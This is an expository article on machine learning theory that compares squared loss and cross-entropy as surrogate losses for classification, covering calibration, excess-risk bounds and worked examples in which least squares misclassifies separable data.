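# Squared loss and cross-entropy in classification: why they often reach the same accuracy, and why low squared loss does not mean lowest error

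## Classification error and the losses used in its place

Classification is the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling an email as spam or not spam. During training, an algorithm uses labelled examples to adjust the classifier's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. For neural networks, that loss is nearly always cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class. Squared loss, the squared difference between the output and a numerical label, is more familiar from regression, where the target is a quantity such as a price. The tutorial *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) presents squared loss as a natural choice for regression because it measures the distance between the predicted and true values.

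Networks trained with squared loss often classify about as well as networks trained with cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses on 28 tasks and found that squared loss gave equal or better accuracy on 22. However, the classifier with the lowest squared loss does not always make the fewest mistakes. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, proved that for some data, the linear classifier that minimises squared loss gets almost everything wrong even though another linear classifier is rarely wrong. Their proof covers every convex loss, including cross-entropy, so this result is not by itself a reason to prefer cross-entropy.

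### Outputs, decisions and margins

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the classifiers discussed here compute a real number f(x) from the input x and predict the class that matches its sign. With more classes, they compute one number per class and predict the class with the largest number. Training changes the function f but not the rule for choosing a class from its output.

Under the decision rule, outputs of 0.01 and 50 lead to the same prediction and therefore the same 0-1 error, which is the share of cases in which the predicted class is wrong. The losses used in training, however, depend on the size of the output, and this difference causes most of the disagreement between squared loss and the 0-1 error.

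For two classes, the losses can be compared using only the margin, m = y·f(x), which is the label times the output. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value equals that of the output. Ben-David and colleagues count an output of exactly 0 as a mistake whichever class is the true one, and the table below uses the same convention.

In terms of the margin, the losses are:

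- Squared loss: (y − f(x))² = (1 − m)². The two forms agree because y² = 1, so that y − f(x) = y(1 − m).
- Cross-entropy: log(1 + e^(−m)), also known as the logistic loss. The model reads its output as a probability 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) for class +1. The true class then has probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), whichever class it is, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that.
- Hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m), the loss that support vector machines minimise.

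Some books scale the output differently. For example, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *Boosting and Additive Trees*, write the logistic loss as log(1 + e^(−2m)). This gives different loss values at the same margin m but describes the same family of models.

| Margin m | 0-1 loss | Squared loss | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
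| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |

All three training losses fall as the output moves from 1 on the wrong side to 1 on the correct side. Beyond that point, hinge loss stays at zero and cross-entropy keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, but squared loss rises again. An output of 3 on the correct side has a squared loss of 4, the same as an output of 1 on the wrong side. The 0-1 error has no such penalty for outputs far on the correct side.

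The table also shows that squared loss is at least as large as 0-1 loss at every margin, so the average squared loss is an upper bound on the error rate. A classifier with an average squared loss of 0.05 misclassifies at most 5% of cases. But if the best squared loss a model can reach is 0.6, its error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, and a second classifier with a higher squared loss may well make fewer mistakes. The same holds for hinge loss and for cross-entropy divided by log 2.

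With several classes, the label becomes a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the true class's position and 0 everywhere else. For example, class 2 out of 3 becomes (0, 1, 0) (Fleuret, *Cross-entropy loss*, lecture slides). Below, f₁, …, f_C are the C outputs, z₁, …, z_C are the entries of the one-hot label, and y is the true class. Squared loss is the sum over all classes of (f_k − z_k)². Cross-entropy first passes the raw outputs, or logits, through the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides it by the sum of the exponentials so that the results sum to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's softmax value, or −f_y + log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_C)). Hinge loss has several multi-class versions; a common one is max(0, 1 − (f_y − the largest other output)).

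Suppose the true class is the second of three and the outputs are (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). Squared loss is 0.06, close to its minimum. Cross-entropy is 0.67, since the softmax gives the true class a probability of only 0.51. If the outputs are (0, 5, 0), squared loss rises to 16 and cross-entropy drops to about 0.01. Both sets of outputs classify the example correctly, but the two losses rank them in opposite orders.

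### Why training does not minimise the error itself

Even when mistakes are what matters, minimising their number directly is difficult for two reasons, one to do with gradients and the other with computation in general.

A linear classifier in the plane has a straight line as its boundary. Shifting the line slightly changes no predictions on the training set unless the line passes over a training point, in which case the number of mistakes jumps. The 0-1 error, plotted against the classifier's weights, is therefore flat between jumps, and its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, as He and Little (2023) point out in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and no such direction exists where the loss is flat.

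One could instead search the regions of constant error one by one, since a finite dataset has only finitely many. He and Little do this for linear classifiers, with an algorithm whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N points in D dimensions. It takes at most 1.2 seconds for 150 points in three dimensions, but at 20 dimensions, which is still very few, N^(D+1) is 150^21, or about 5 × 10^45. On the small datasets where the search is feasible, the exact solution usually had higher test accuracy than the standard approximate methods, so using a substitute loss can lower test accuracy, at least for small linear problems.

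A fundamentally faster method is unlikely to exist, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits this result to Johnson and Preparata, in 1978. Finding even a roughly accurate classifier can be hard. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on slightly more than half of the examples, even when an "and" of yes-or-no features, which is itself a linear classifier, labels almost all of them correctly.

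These results concern the worst case. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels them all correctly, an algorithm can find such a classifier efficiently. *Noise in Classification* (2020) shows that assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, or about how the labels came to be wrong, can also make efficient algorithms possible. The proofs of NP-hardness apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that the evidence of hardness for algorithms that may return any rule rests on cryptographic and average-case assumptions.

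In practice, people replace the 0-1 error with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise, such as squared loss, cross-entropy or hinge loss. All three are convex functions of the margin, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never dips below the curve. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) explains that convexity is useful because, when the output is linear in the parameters, the average loss is convex in the parameters too, so every local minimum is a global one. A deep network's output is not linear in its weights, so it has no such guarantee, but the surrogate still gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

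Bartlett and colleagues also give a statistical reason for using a surrogate loss. For some very rich sets of functions, theory gives an upper bound on the expected loss of the function that minimises a surrogate on the training data, but no comparable bound is possible for the function that minimises the number of training mistakes.

### Training loss, test loss and the model

Much confusion about squared loss comes from failing to distinguish the loss that training minimises from the loss used to evaluate the result. The training loss is an average over the examples the algorithm has seen, while the test loss is an average over new examples and can be a different kind of loss. Most experiments in this field train with squared loss and then count mistakes. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) base their whole analysis on this distinction in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized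 regimes*.

A surrogate loss can keep falling after the classifier stops making mistakes on its training examples, as a simulation by Hastie and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier by boosting, which adds up many weak classifiers one at a time and in this case minimised another surrogate, the exponential loss e^(−m). After about 250 rounds the classifier made no mistakes on its 2,000 training examples, so training error could no longer show any improvement. But the exponential loss on those examples kept falling, and so did the error rate on 10,000 new examples, which reached 5.8% after 400 rounds.

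The model class, the set of functions that training can choose from, is also separate from the loss. It might be all linear functions of the input, or the much larger set of functions that a given network can compute. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained classifier: the sample is finite, the model class may contain no good function, and the surrogate is not the 0-1 loss. A poor result with squared loss could come from any of these, so a comparison of losses has to hold the sample and model class fixed or argue that they do not matter.

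To isolate the effect of the surrogate, theorists assume unlimited data and a model class that contains every function. The analysis then depends on the conditional class probability η(x), the probability that an input x belongs to class +1. If 70% of the cases with a certain x are positive, then η(x) = 0.7, and the best prediction is +1, which is wrong 30% of the time. The rule that always picks the more probable class is the Bayes classifier, and no classifier has a lower 0-1 error. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if its minimiser under these ideal conditions always has the same sign as the Bayes classifier, as is true of all three surrogates in the table.

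The ideal conditions never quite hold. A linear model may be unable to approximate η(x). Modern networks, by contrast, are often overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. In the overparameterised linear setting of Muthukumar and colleagues, the training data are always separable, and infinitely many weight vectors reproduce every training label exactly. All of these have zero squared training loss, but some classify new examples better than others, so the outcome depends on which one the training algorithm reaches.

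### The received view

Textbooks and lecture courses have mostly advised against squared loss for classification. Hastie and colleagues write that it is "generally not a good choice". Grosse's *Training a Classifier* lists both squared loss and classification error as problematic cost functions. Fleuret objects that squared loss assumes Gaussian noise around a target whose value has geometric meaning, and that class labels have no such meaning.

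Hui and Belkin write that the accepted justification for cross-entropy and hinge loss is that they are better surrogates for the 0-1 loss than squared loss is, and cite the 2016 deep learning textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues as an example. In the cited passage, from the chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, Goodfellow and colleagues argue only that cross-entropy lets the model estimate the conditional class probabilities, and that a model that does this well can pick the class with the lowest expected error. They do not mention squared loss or hinge loss there.

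The book's objection to squared loss is in an earlier chapter, *Deep Feedforward Networks*, and concerns gradients. When a softmax output saturates, that is, comes very close to 0 or 1, squared loss gives it almost no gradient, even if the prediction is wrong. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because its logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax. This is a good argument against applying squared loss to softmax outputs, but a much weaker one against applying it to the raw outputs, which are linear and, as the same chapter notes, do not saturate.

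Two papers that share an author, Belkin, disagree on whether theory supports the broader claim. Muthukumar and colleagues grant that the theory of surrogate losses offers arguments for the logistic and hinge losses over squared loss, while Hui and Belkin find little theoretical analysis in favour of that view. The disagreement is partly about what counts as support. Ben-David and colleagues derive an error guarantee for hinge loss that is better than any possible for squared loss, but they compare the losses on worst-case data, and the ranking on ordinary data could be quite different.

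## What minimising squared loss estimates, and how that bounds the error

With unlimited data and a free choice of function, the output at one input doesn't constrain the output at another, so we can find the best output for each input separately. The result shows what minimising each loss estimates, and it leads to a bound on the error rate that also holds for functions that don't minimise the loss.

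### The function that minimises each loss

Take an input x whose label is +1 with probability η and −1 with probability 1 − η. If the output is p, the squared loss is (1 − p)² for a positive label and (1 + p)² for a negative one, so the expected loss is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)(1 + p)² = (p − (2η − 1))² + 4η(1 − η).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term vanishes at p = 2η − 1. Over all functions, then, the minimiser of squared loss is f∗(x) = 2η(x) − 1, which is also the average label at x. The remainder, 4η(1 − η), comes from the randomness of the labels, and no function can remove it. Averaging over inputs gives the excess squared risk of any function f:

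excess squared risk = E[(f(x) − f∗(x))²].

Minimising squared loss means getting as close as possible to f∗ in mean squared distance. With several classes and one-hot labels, the same calculation for each output gives the probability of its class, so the largest output belongs to the most probable class.

For cross-entropy, the expected loss at x is η log(1 + e^(−p)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^p). Its derivative is ((1 − η)e^p − η)/(1 + e^p), which is zero when e^p = η/(1 − η). The minimiser is therefore the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)). For hinge loss, the minimiser is the label of the more probable class, +1 or −1.

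| η | Squared loss | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.20 | −1 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 1 |

In every row, the three outputs have the same sign as the Bayes classifier. Given unlimited data and model flexibility, these losses therefore lead to the same predicted classes. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, lists these minimisers and uses them to explain why methods that don't directly minimise the number of mistakes can still produce good classifiers. According to Zhang, researchers had until then mostly regarded convex surrogates as a computational trick.

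η can be recovered from the minimiser of squared loss as (f + 1)/2 and from the minimiser of cross-entropy as 1/(1 + e^(−f)), but the minimiser of hinge loss shows only which class is more likely. With cross-entropy, the optimal output grows in magnitude without limit as η approaches 0 or 1, and the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Zhang gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999, where one model puts that probability at 1 and another puts it at 0.1. The first model is far better for almost any practical purpose, but its cross-entropy is infinite once a single tail has come up, so the second has the lower cross-entropy. Under squared loss, the first model's excess risk is 0.000004 and the second's is about 3.2.

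Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, argue that squared loss is the natural choice when the probabilities matter. They trained image classifiers with both losses and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, the gap was 0.028 with cross-entropy and 0.0097 with squared loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.094 with cross-entropy and 0.068 with squared loss. The same networks had similar accuracies, 95.15% with cross-entropy and 95.04% with squared loss on CIFAR-10, and 79.82% and 78.91% on CIFAR-100. Another architecture, a wide residual network, was more accurate with squared loss, by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100.

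Hu and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the calibration gap is less convincing than the measurements. If a network's outputs cannot exceed C in size, cross-entropy training cannot produce a probability above e^C/(1 + e^C). But for C = 5 that ceiling is 0.993, so it matters only for nearly certain cases. The ceiling would also make networks underconfident, whereas those trained with cross-entropy were overconfident. The gap probably comes more from training on a finite sample than from the functions in the table.

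### Which losses have the right sign

Some reasonable-looking losses are not classification-calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest expected loss over outputs that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss over all outputs. For squared loss, the best output without the right sign is 0, with an expected loss of 1, while the best output overall has an expected loss of 4η(1 − η). The difference is (2η − 1)², which is positive unless η = 1/2, so squared loss is classification-calibrated.

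Bartlett and colleagues prove a quicker test for convex losses. Such a loss is classification-calibrated exactly when, as a function of the margin, it is differentiable at 0 with a negative derivative. The slopes at 0 are −2 for squared loss, −1 for hinge loss and −1/2 for cross-entropy, so all three are classification-calibrated. Squared loss rises again beyond a margin of 1, but this doesn't affect the result because the test uses only the slope at 0.

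One of their examples fails this condition. The loss is e^(−2m) for margins up to 0 and e^(−m) for positive margins, so it is convex and always decreasing but has a kink at 0. For any η between 1/3 and 2/3, the best output is exactly 0, which doesn't indicate which class is more likely, so a classifier could minimise this loss perfectly and still have to guess on those inputs.

Bartlett and colleagues also justify the definition by showing that, if a loss is classification-calibrated, any sequence of functions whose expected loss approaches the minimum has an error rate that approaches the Bayes classifier's, whatever the data distribution. If the loss is not classification-calibrated, this fails for some distribution and some sequence of functions. Zhang had earlier proved a quantitative link between expected loss and error rate for convex losses, under somewhat stronger conditions.

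### From squared loss to the error rate

For squared loss, the link between the two risks has a short proof, but it needs one change of convention. So far, an output of exactly 0 has counted as a mistake for either class. Here it has to count as a prediction, say of class −1, as in the work of Bartlett and colleagues. Otherwise, a function that outputs 0 where η = 1/2 would have no excess squared risk there but would always be wrong.

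Start with a single input. If f predicts the same class as the Bayes classifier, it adds no error. If it predicts the other class, it is wrong with the larger of the probabilities η and 1 − η instead of the smaller, and the difference between them is |2η − 1|. Averaging over inputs gives an exact formula:

excess 0-1 error = E[|2η(x) − 1|, counted only where f and f∗ predict different classes].

Now |2η − 1| is just |f∗|, the distance from f∗ to zero. Where f and f∗ predict different classes, zero lies between them or coincides with one of them, so the distance from f∗ to f is at least the distance from f∗ to zero. The formula therefore gives at most the average of |f − f∗| over those inputs, and including all the other inputs can only increase it:

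excess 0-1 error ≤ E|f(x) − f∗(x)|.

Finally, the average of a quantity is never more than the square root of the average of its square. Applied to |f − f∗|, this gives

excess 0-1 error ≤ √E[(f(x) − f∗(x))²] = √(excess squared risk).

The bound holds for every function and every data distribution, so if the excess squared risk goes to zero, the excess error does too. Because of the square root, however, an excess squared risk of 0.01 guarantees only that the error rate is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing that it is within one percentage point requires an excess squared risk of 0.0001.

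This is the best possible bound of its general form. Suppose that f∗ equals 0.1 at every input, so 55% of labels are positive everywhere, and that f is 0 everywhere and so predicts −1. The excess squared risk is 0.01 and the excess error is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, which equals the bound. Bartlett and colleagues prove that every nonnegative surrogate loss has its own best possible bound of this kind, and that some distribution comes arbitrarily close to it.

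The bound for cross-entropy also has a square root. With the constants Zhang derives, the excess error is at most √(2 × excess cross-entropy). This comparison does not show that cross-entropy is a better substitute for the 0-1 error than squared loss.

Hinge loss has a better bound, since its excess error is at most its excess hinge loss, with no square root. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because f then has to approximate a function that jumps between −1 and +1. Bartlett and colleagues also find that a more curved loss gives a weaker bound on the error but can let the surrogate risk fall faster as the sample grows.

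### A lower squared loss can mean more mistakes

The bound limits the error of a function with low squared loss, but one function can have lower squared loss than another and still have higher error. For example, at an input with η = 0.6, f∗ = 0.2 and the best prediction is +1. An output of −0.01 has an excess squared loss of (−0.01 − 0.2)² = 0.0441. An output of 0.9 has an excess of (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49, eleven times as much. But the output of 0.9 predicts +1 and is wrong 40% of the time, while the output of −0.01 predicts −1 and is wrong 60% of the time.

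Both outputs satisfy the bound. For −0.01, the bound on the excess error is 0.21 and the actual excess is 0.2. For 0.9, the bound is 0.7 and the actual excess is zero. Squared loss increases equally in both directions from 0.2, but the 0-1 error changes only at zero.

Cross-entropy can also assign a lower loss to an output with the wrong sign than to one with the right sign. At η = 0.6, an output of −0.01 has an expected cross-entropy of 0.69 and an output of 3 has 1.25, although only the output of 3 has the right sign. This would be harmless if the algorithm could choose any output, because it would choose 0.2 under squared loss or the log-odds under cross-entropy, and both have the right sign. It matters when the algorithm can't produce those outputs and has to choose the one with the lowest loss among the rest.

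### Learning the sign faster than the function

Squared loss can also benefit from the fact that only the sign of the estimate determines the predicted class. Suppose there is a single input, again with η = 0.6, and the algorithm estimates f∗ = 0.2 from n labels. The least-squares estimate is the average label, and its expected excess squared loss is 0.96/n. The classifier chooses the wrong class only if the average is zero or below. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the probability of that is at most e^(−0.02n). Going from 500 to 1,000 labels halves the expected excess squared loss, from 0.0019 to 0.00096, but lowers the bound on the probability of choosing the wrong class from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 485 million.

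The example works because f∗ is a fixed distance from zero. The corresponding assumption for many inputs is the hard-margin condition (unrelated to the hard-margin SVM), which requires |2η(x) − 1| ≥ δ for some δ > 0 and essentially every x. The labels can still be noisy, as long as the two classes are not close to equally likely at any of these inputs.

This condition removes the square root from the bound. Where |f∗| is at least δ, |f∗| is at most (f∗)²/δ. Substituting this into the exact formula for the excess error shows that the excess error is at most (excess squared risk)/δ. If every η is below 0.1 or above 0.9, then δ = 0.8, and an excess squared risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.0125, compared with 0.1 from the square-root bound.

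Tsybakov's noise condition is weaker than this one. It allows some inputs near η = 1/2, but requires that the share of inputs with |2η(x) − 1| < t be at most a constant times t^κ. Under this condition, the general theorem of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the excess error for squared loss by a constant times the excess squared risk to the power (κ + 1)/(κ + 2). This exponent rises from 1/2 at κ = 0 towards 1 as κ grows.

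Even a power of 1 cannot produce exponential rates by itself, because the squared risk falls only polynomially with the number of examples in the usual kernel regression problems. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2017) avoid the squared risk in *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods*. They study kernel methods, which build a function from similarities K(x, x′) between inputs, and train them by stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step. The objective is squared loss plus a penalty λ‖g‖² on the size of the function g.

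Their main assumptions are the hard-margin condition and a condition on g_λ, the function that minimises the penalised objective with unlimited data. For some fixed λ > 0, g_λ must have the right sign and be at least δ/2 away from zero at almost every input. They also assume independent examples and a bounded kernel, K(x, x) ≤ R². Because the kernel is bounded, two functions within δ/(2R) of each other in the norm ‖·‖ differ by less than δ/2 at every input. So once the learned function is that close to g_λ, it predicts the same class as the Bayes classifier at almost every input, and its excess error is exactly zero.

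The last step is to bound the probability that training has not come that close. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that, with a constant step size and averaging over the second half of the steps, the expected excess error is at most 4 exp(−δ²K_R(n + 1)) once n passes a threshold. K_R is a constant that depends on the kernel, λ and the data. With step sizes that shrink as 1/√n and no averaging, the exponent grows as √n instead of n. Earlier work had proved exponential rates for exact minimisers of a penalised loss, and this result extends them to stochastic gradient descent.

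The assumptions can hold when two groups of inputs are separated by a gap and labels are flipped at random with probability p < 1/2. Then δ = 1 − 2p, so flipping 20% of the labels, for example, gives δ = 0.6, and a rich enough kernel ensures that the condition on g_λ holds. Because the penalty λ stays fixed, the learned function approaches g_λ, which generally differs from f∗. Its excess squared risk may therefore never reach zero, even though its excess error vanishes exponentially fast.

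Hu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to neural networks with one hidden layer that is extremely wide compared with the number of training examples. In this setting, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, gradient descent behaves almost like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. They train the networks with squared loss and a penalty on the weights, and cover two cases.

If the labels are noisy, η is smooth and Tsybakov's condition holds, the excess error falls at least as fast as n^(−d(κ + 1)/((2d − 1)(κ + 2))), where d is the input dimension. Hu and colleagues also bound the largest error in the estimate of η at any input, but that bound falls only as n^(−1/(4d − 2)). With d = 10 and a very large κ, halving the bound on the excess error takes about 3.7 times as many examples, while halving the bound on the error in η takes 2^38 times as many, or about 270 billion. These are upper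 bounds, and accuracy at every input is a demanding goal, but they show how much easier it can be to learn which side of 1/2 a probability is on than to estimate it accurately everywhere.

If the labels contain no noise and a positive distance separates the two classes, the error is zero with probability at least 1 − ε − C₁e^(−C₂n), where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ε can be as small as desired if the network is wide enough. The boundary between the classes can have any shape, and the result holds even without the penalty, when the network fits every training label. The kernel result of Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, by contrast, allows flipped labels.

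Practical networks have finite width, and their features change during training, which a fixed kernel does not capture. *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) therefore studies fully connected networks outside the kernel regime, under the hard-margin condition. It shows that for networks with tanh or sigmoid units, the excess error can fall as n^(−k) for any k > 0, provided that f∗ has enough derivatives. For ReLU networks, the result needs a less standard assumption that ties the smoothness of f∗ to the distribution of the inputs.

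With the usual squared penalty on the weights, the constants in their theorem for tanh networks imply that beating a rate of 1/n in 10 dimensions takes more than 590 derivatives. Their own small experiment was much more favourable: a ReLU network's test error fell roughly as n^(−1.62) on a two-dimensional toy dataset that met the hard-margin condition, compared with n^(−0.77) on a dataset that met only the weaker noise condition.

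Tepakbong and colleagues prove an exponential rate only when some network in the model class equals f∗ exactly. It is still unknown whether ordinary networks can match the exponential rates of kernel methods when f∗ is only smooth. Tepakbong and colleagues' theorems also concern the network with the lowest penalised training loss, which gradient descent may not find. Hu and colleagues instead analyse the network that gradient descent produces.

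### The model class has to come close to f∗

All these guarantees depend on which functions the model class contains. Zhang splits the excess squared risk of the trained function into two parts: ε₁, the lowest excess squared risk of any function in the class, and ε₂, the amount by which the trained function's risk exceeds that minimum. The excess error is then at most √(ε₁ + ε₂). More data and better optimisation can reduce ε₂ but not ε₁. If the best function in the class has an excess squared risk of 0.16, the bound on excess error can't fall below 40 percentage points.

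Very flexible model classes avoid the problem because they can approximate every possible η. For example, Zhang proves that some kernel methods approach the lowest possible error rate for any data distribution, provided the penalty loosens suitably as the sample grows. The faster rates need a similar assumption: that g_λ already has the right signs, that f∗ is smooth enough for a network to approximate, or that some network reproduces f∗ exactly.

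A linear model with unbounded input cannot match f∗ exactly unless it is constant, because f∗ always stays between −1 and +1. With cross-entropy, the model has to approximate the log-odds instead, which can take any value. A class of models can therefore contain the minimiser of one loss but be far from the minimiser of the other, and the two losses can then lead to different classifiers even with unlimited data.

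Squared loss has difficulty partly because it penalises outputs that are too far on the correct side. Zhang considers a modified version, max(0, 1 − m)², that drops this penalty. Its minimiser is still 2η − 1 wherever the labels are noisy, but where η = 1, an output of 5 now has the same loss as an output of 1. The lowest excess risk in a given class is never higher than with ordinary squared loss, so the bound on the error is at least as good.

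When the function class contains nothing close to f∗, minimising squared loss finds the nearest function in mean squared distance, but that function may have the wrong sign on many inputs. It can even misclassify some of the data when another function in the same class would classify all of it correctly. Classification calibration does not rule this out, and Bartlett and colleagues do not analyse the error due to a limited function class.

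## Separable data that a least-squares classifier gets wrong

Least squares, which fits a linear function by minimising squared loss, can misclassify linearly separable data, even with only four points and no label noise. Squared loss penalises outputs that are too far on the correct side, so a few easy, distant points can pull the boundary towards them and past other points of their own class.

### Four points on a line

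Suppose two points at x = 0 have the label −1, and one point at x = 1 and one at x = 10 have the label +1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies all four correctly. The inputs average 2.75 and the labels average 0, so the least-squares slope is the sum of (x − 2.75)y divided by the sum of (x − 2.75)², or 11/70.75. The fitted line is

f(x) = 0.155x − 0.428,

which crosses zero at x = 2.75. It predicts −1 at x = 1, an error rate of 25%. The table compares it with the line 2x − 1, which makes no mistakes.

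| x | Label | Least-squares output | Squared loss | Output of 2x − 1 | Squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (two points) | −1 | −0.43 | 0.33 each | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.27 | 1.62 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | +1 | 1.13 | 0.02 | 19 | 324 |

The line 2x − 1 fits three of the points exactly, but at x = 10 its output is 19 and the label is 1, a squared error of 324. A flatter line can have a lower loss and still classify every point correctly, but no line that classifies every point correctly has an average squared loss below 0.635. The least-squares line has an average squared loss of 0.572, so it must misclassify at least one point.

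At the least-squares solution, the errors f(x) − y sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by x. The output is 1.272 too low at x = 1 and 0.127 too high at x = 10, so these two errors cancel when each is multiplied by its x. A steeper line would reduce the error at x = 1, but it would raise the output at x = 10 by ten times as much.

When the two classes have equally many points, the least-squares boundary passes through the mean of all the inputs. The textbook chapter *Linear Discriminant Functions* derives a version of this for unequal classes, with targets rescaled by class size. If the last point is at x = L instead of 10, the boundary is at (1 + L)/4, so the point at x = 1 is on the correct side only if L is below 3.

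The error rate can be much higher than 25%. For example, a dataset could have 1,000 points labelled −1 at x = 0, 999 points labelled +1 at x = 1, and one point labelled +1 at x = L. If L is above 1,001, the mean of x is above 1, so least squares misclassifies all 999 points at x = 1, almost half of the data.

In these examples, least squares puts the points in the right order, so moving the threshold would fix the classifier. Hastie and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the fewest training errors, and report that this works well in practice. But with more than one input, the direction of the boundary can be wrong too. For example, suppose three points labelled +1 are at (1, 2), (1, −2) and (10, 10), and three labelled −1 are at the mirror-image positions (−1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−10, −10). The sign of the first coordinate classifies all six correctly. Least squares gives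 0.291x₁ − 0.177x₂, which is −0.063 at (1, 2) and +0.063 at (−1, −2). No threshold can fix this, because a negative example scores higher than a positive one.

Textbooks give similar examples. *Linear Methods for Classification*, another chapter of the book by Hastie and colleagues, plots 20 separable points, one of which least squares misclassifies. *Linear Models for Classification*, from a different textbook, adds a group of points far from the least-squares boundary but already on the correct side, and the boundary moves substantially. Logistic regression, a linear model trained with cross-entropy, is not sensitive to these points in this way.

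### Why cross-entropy separates the same data

On separable data, a linear model can bring its cross-entropy training loss as close to zero as desired, but only by classifying every example correctly. Suppose a linear function f gives each example a positive margin m. Multiplying f by a constant c > 0 leaves its predictions unchanged and turns each margin into cm. Each example's loss, log(1 + e^(−cm)), goes to zero as c grows.

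If f misclassifies even one example, that example's margin is zero or negative and its loss is at least log 2, or 0.69, for every c, so the average over n examples is at least 0.69/n. In the four-point example, any line with an average cross-entropy below 0.173 therefore classifies all the points correctly. The line 4x − 2 has an average of 0.095, and 10x − 5 has an average of 0.005.

No finite weights achieve zero loss, so there is no minimiser. But cross-entropy is convex in the weights of a linear model, and gradient descent with a small enough step size brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Once the loss falls below 0.69/n, the model makes no training mistakes. *Linear Methods for Classification* also argues that logistic regression always finds a separating boundary if there is one, because it can drive the log-likelihood to zero.

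The distant point does not cause errors under cross-entropy, because its influence shrinks as its margin grows. The slope of the loss at margin m is −1/(1 + e^m), so under the line 4x − 2, the point at x = 10 has a margin of 38 and almost no effect on the gradient.

The four-point example also contradicts a remark by Ben-David and colleagues that a convex loss guarantees zero error on linearly separable data if and only if it is classification-calibrated. They are discussing linear predictors with a bias term and inputs of length at most 1. Dividing each x by 10 brings the four points within that limit without changing any predictions. Squared loss is convex and classification-calibrated, but its minimiser has an error rate of 25% on these points.

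The remark fails because classification calibration concerns the minimiser over all functions, not only linear ones. For the four points, that minimiser is −1 at x = 0 and +1 at both x = 1 and x = 10. A linear function can match the signs of these values but not the values themselves. Ben-David and colleagues' main theorems do not rely on the remark, and they allow for data that no linear classifier gets entirely right.

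The property that squared loss lacks here is called realisable consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) calls data realisable by a model class if some function in the class gives every example the right sign. A surrogate is realisable-consistent for that class if minimising it on such data leads to zero error. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) credits the term to Long and Servedio, and describes a surrogate with a related property for systems that can hand decisions to a human. That result assumes the model class is closed under scaling, as linear functions and feedforward networks are. The cross-entropy argument above needs the same assumption, since it multiplies f by ever larger constants. Scaling f up does not help squared loss, because it pushes the outputs past their targets.

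### A middle class that never wins

With three or more classes, least squares can fail even without a distant point. Suppose three equally common classes are at x = −1, 0 and 1. Least squares with one-hot labels fits a separate line for each class, and the three lines are

f₁(x) = 1/3 − x/2, f₂(x) = 1/3, f₃(x) = 1/3 + x/2.

The label for the middle class is 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. Its average is 1/3 and it has no linear trend, so the least-squares line is flat at 1/3. The first class has the highest score to the left of zero, and the third class does to the right. All three scores are equal at x = 0, so the middle class never has the highest score alone. If its points were spread slightly around zero, the classifier would assign all of them except those exactly at zero to a neighbouring class. Hastie and colleagues call this problem masking.

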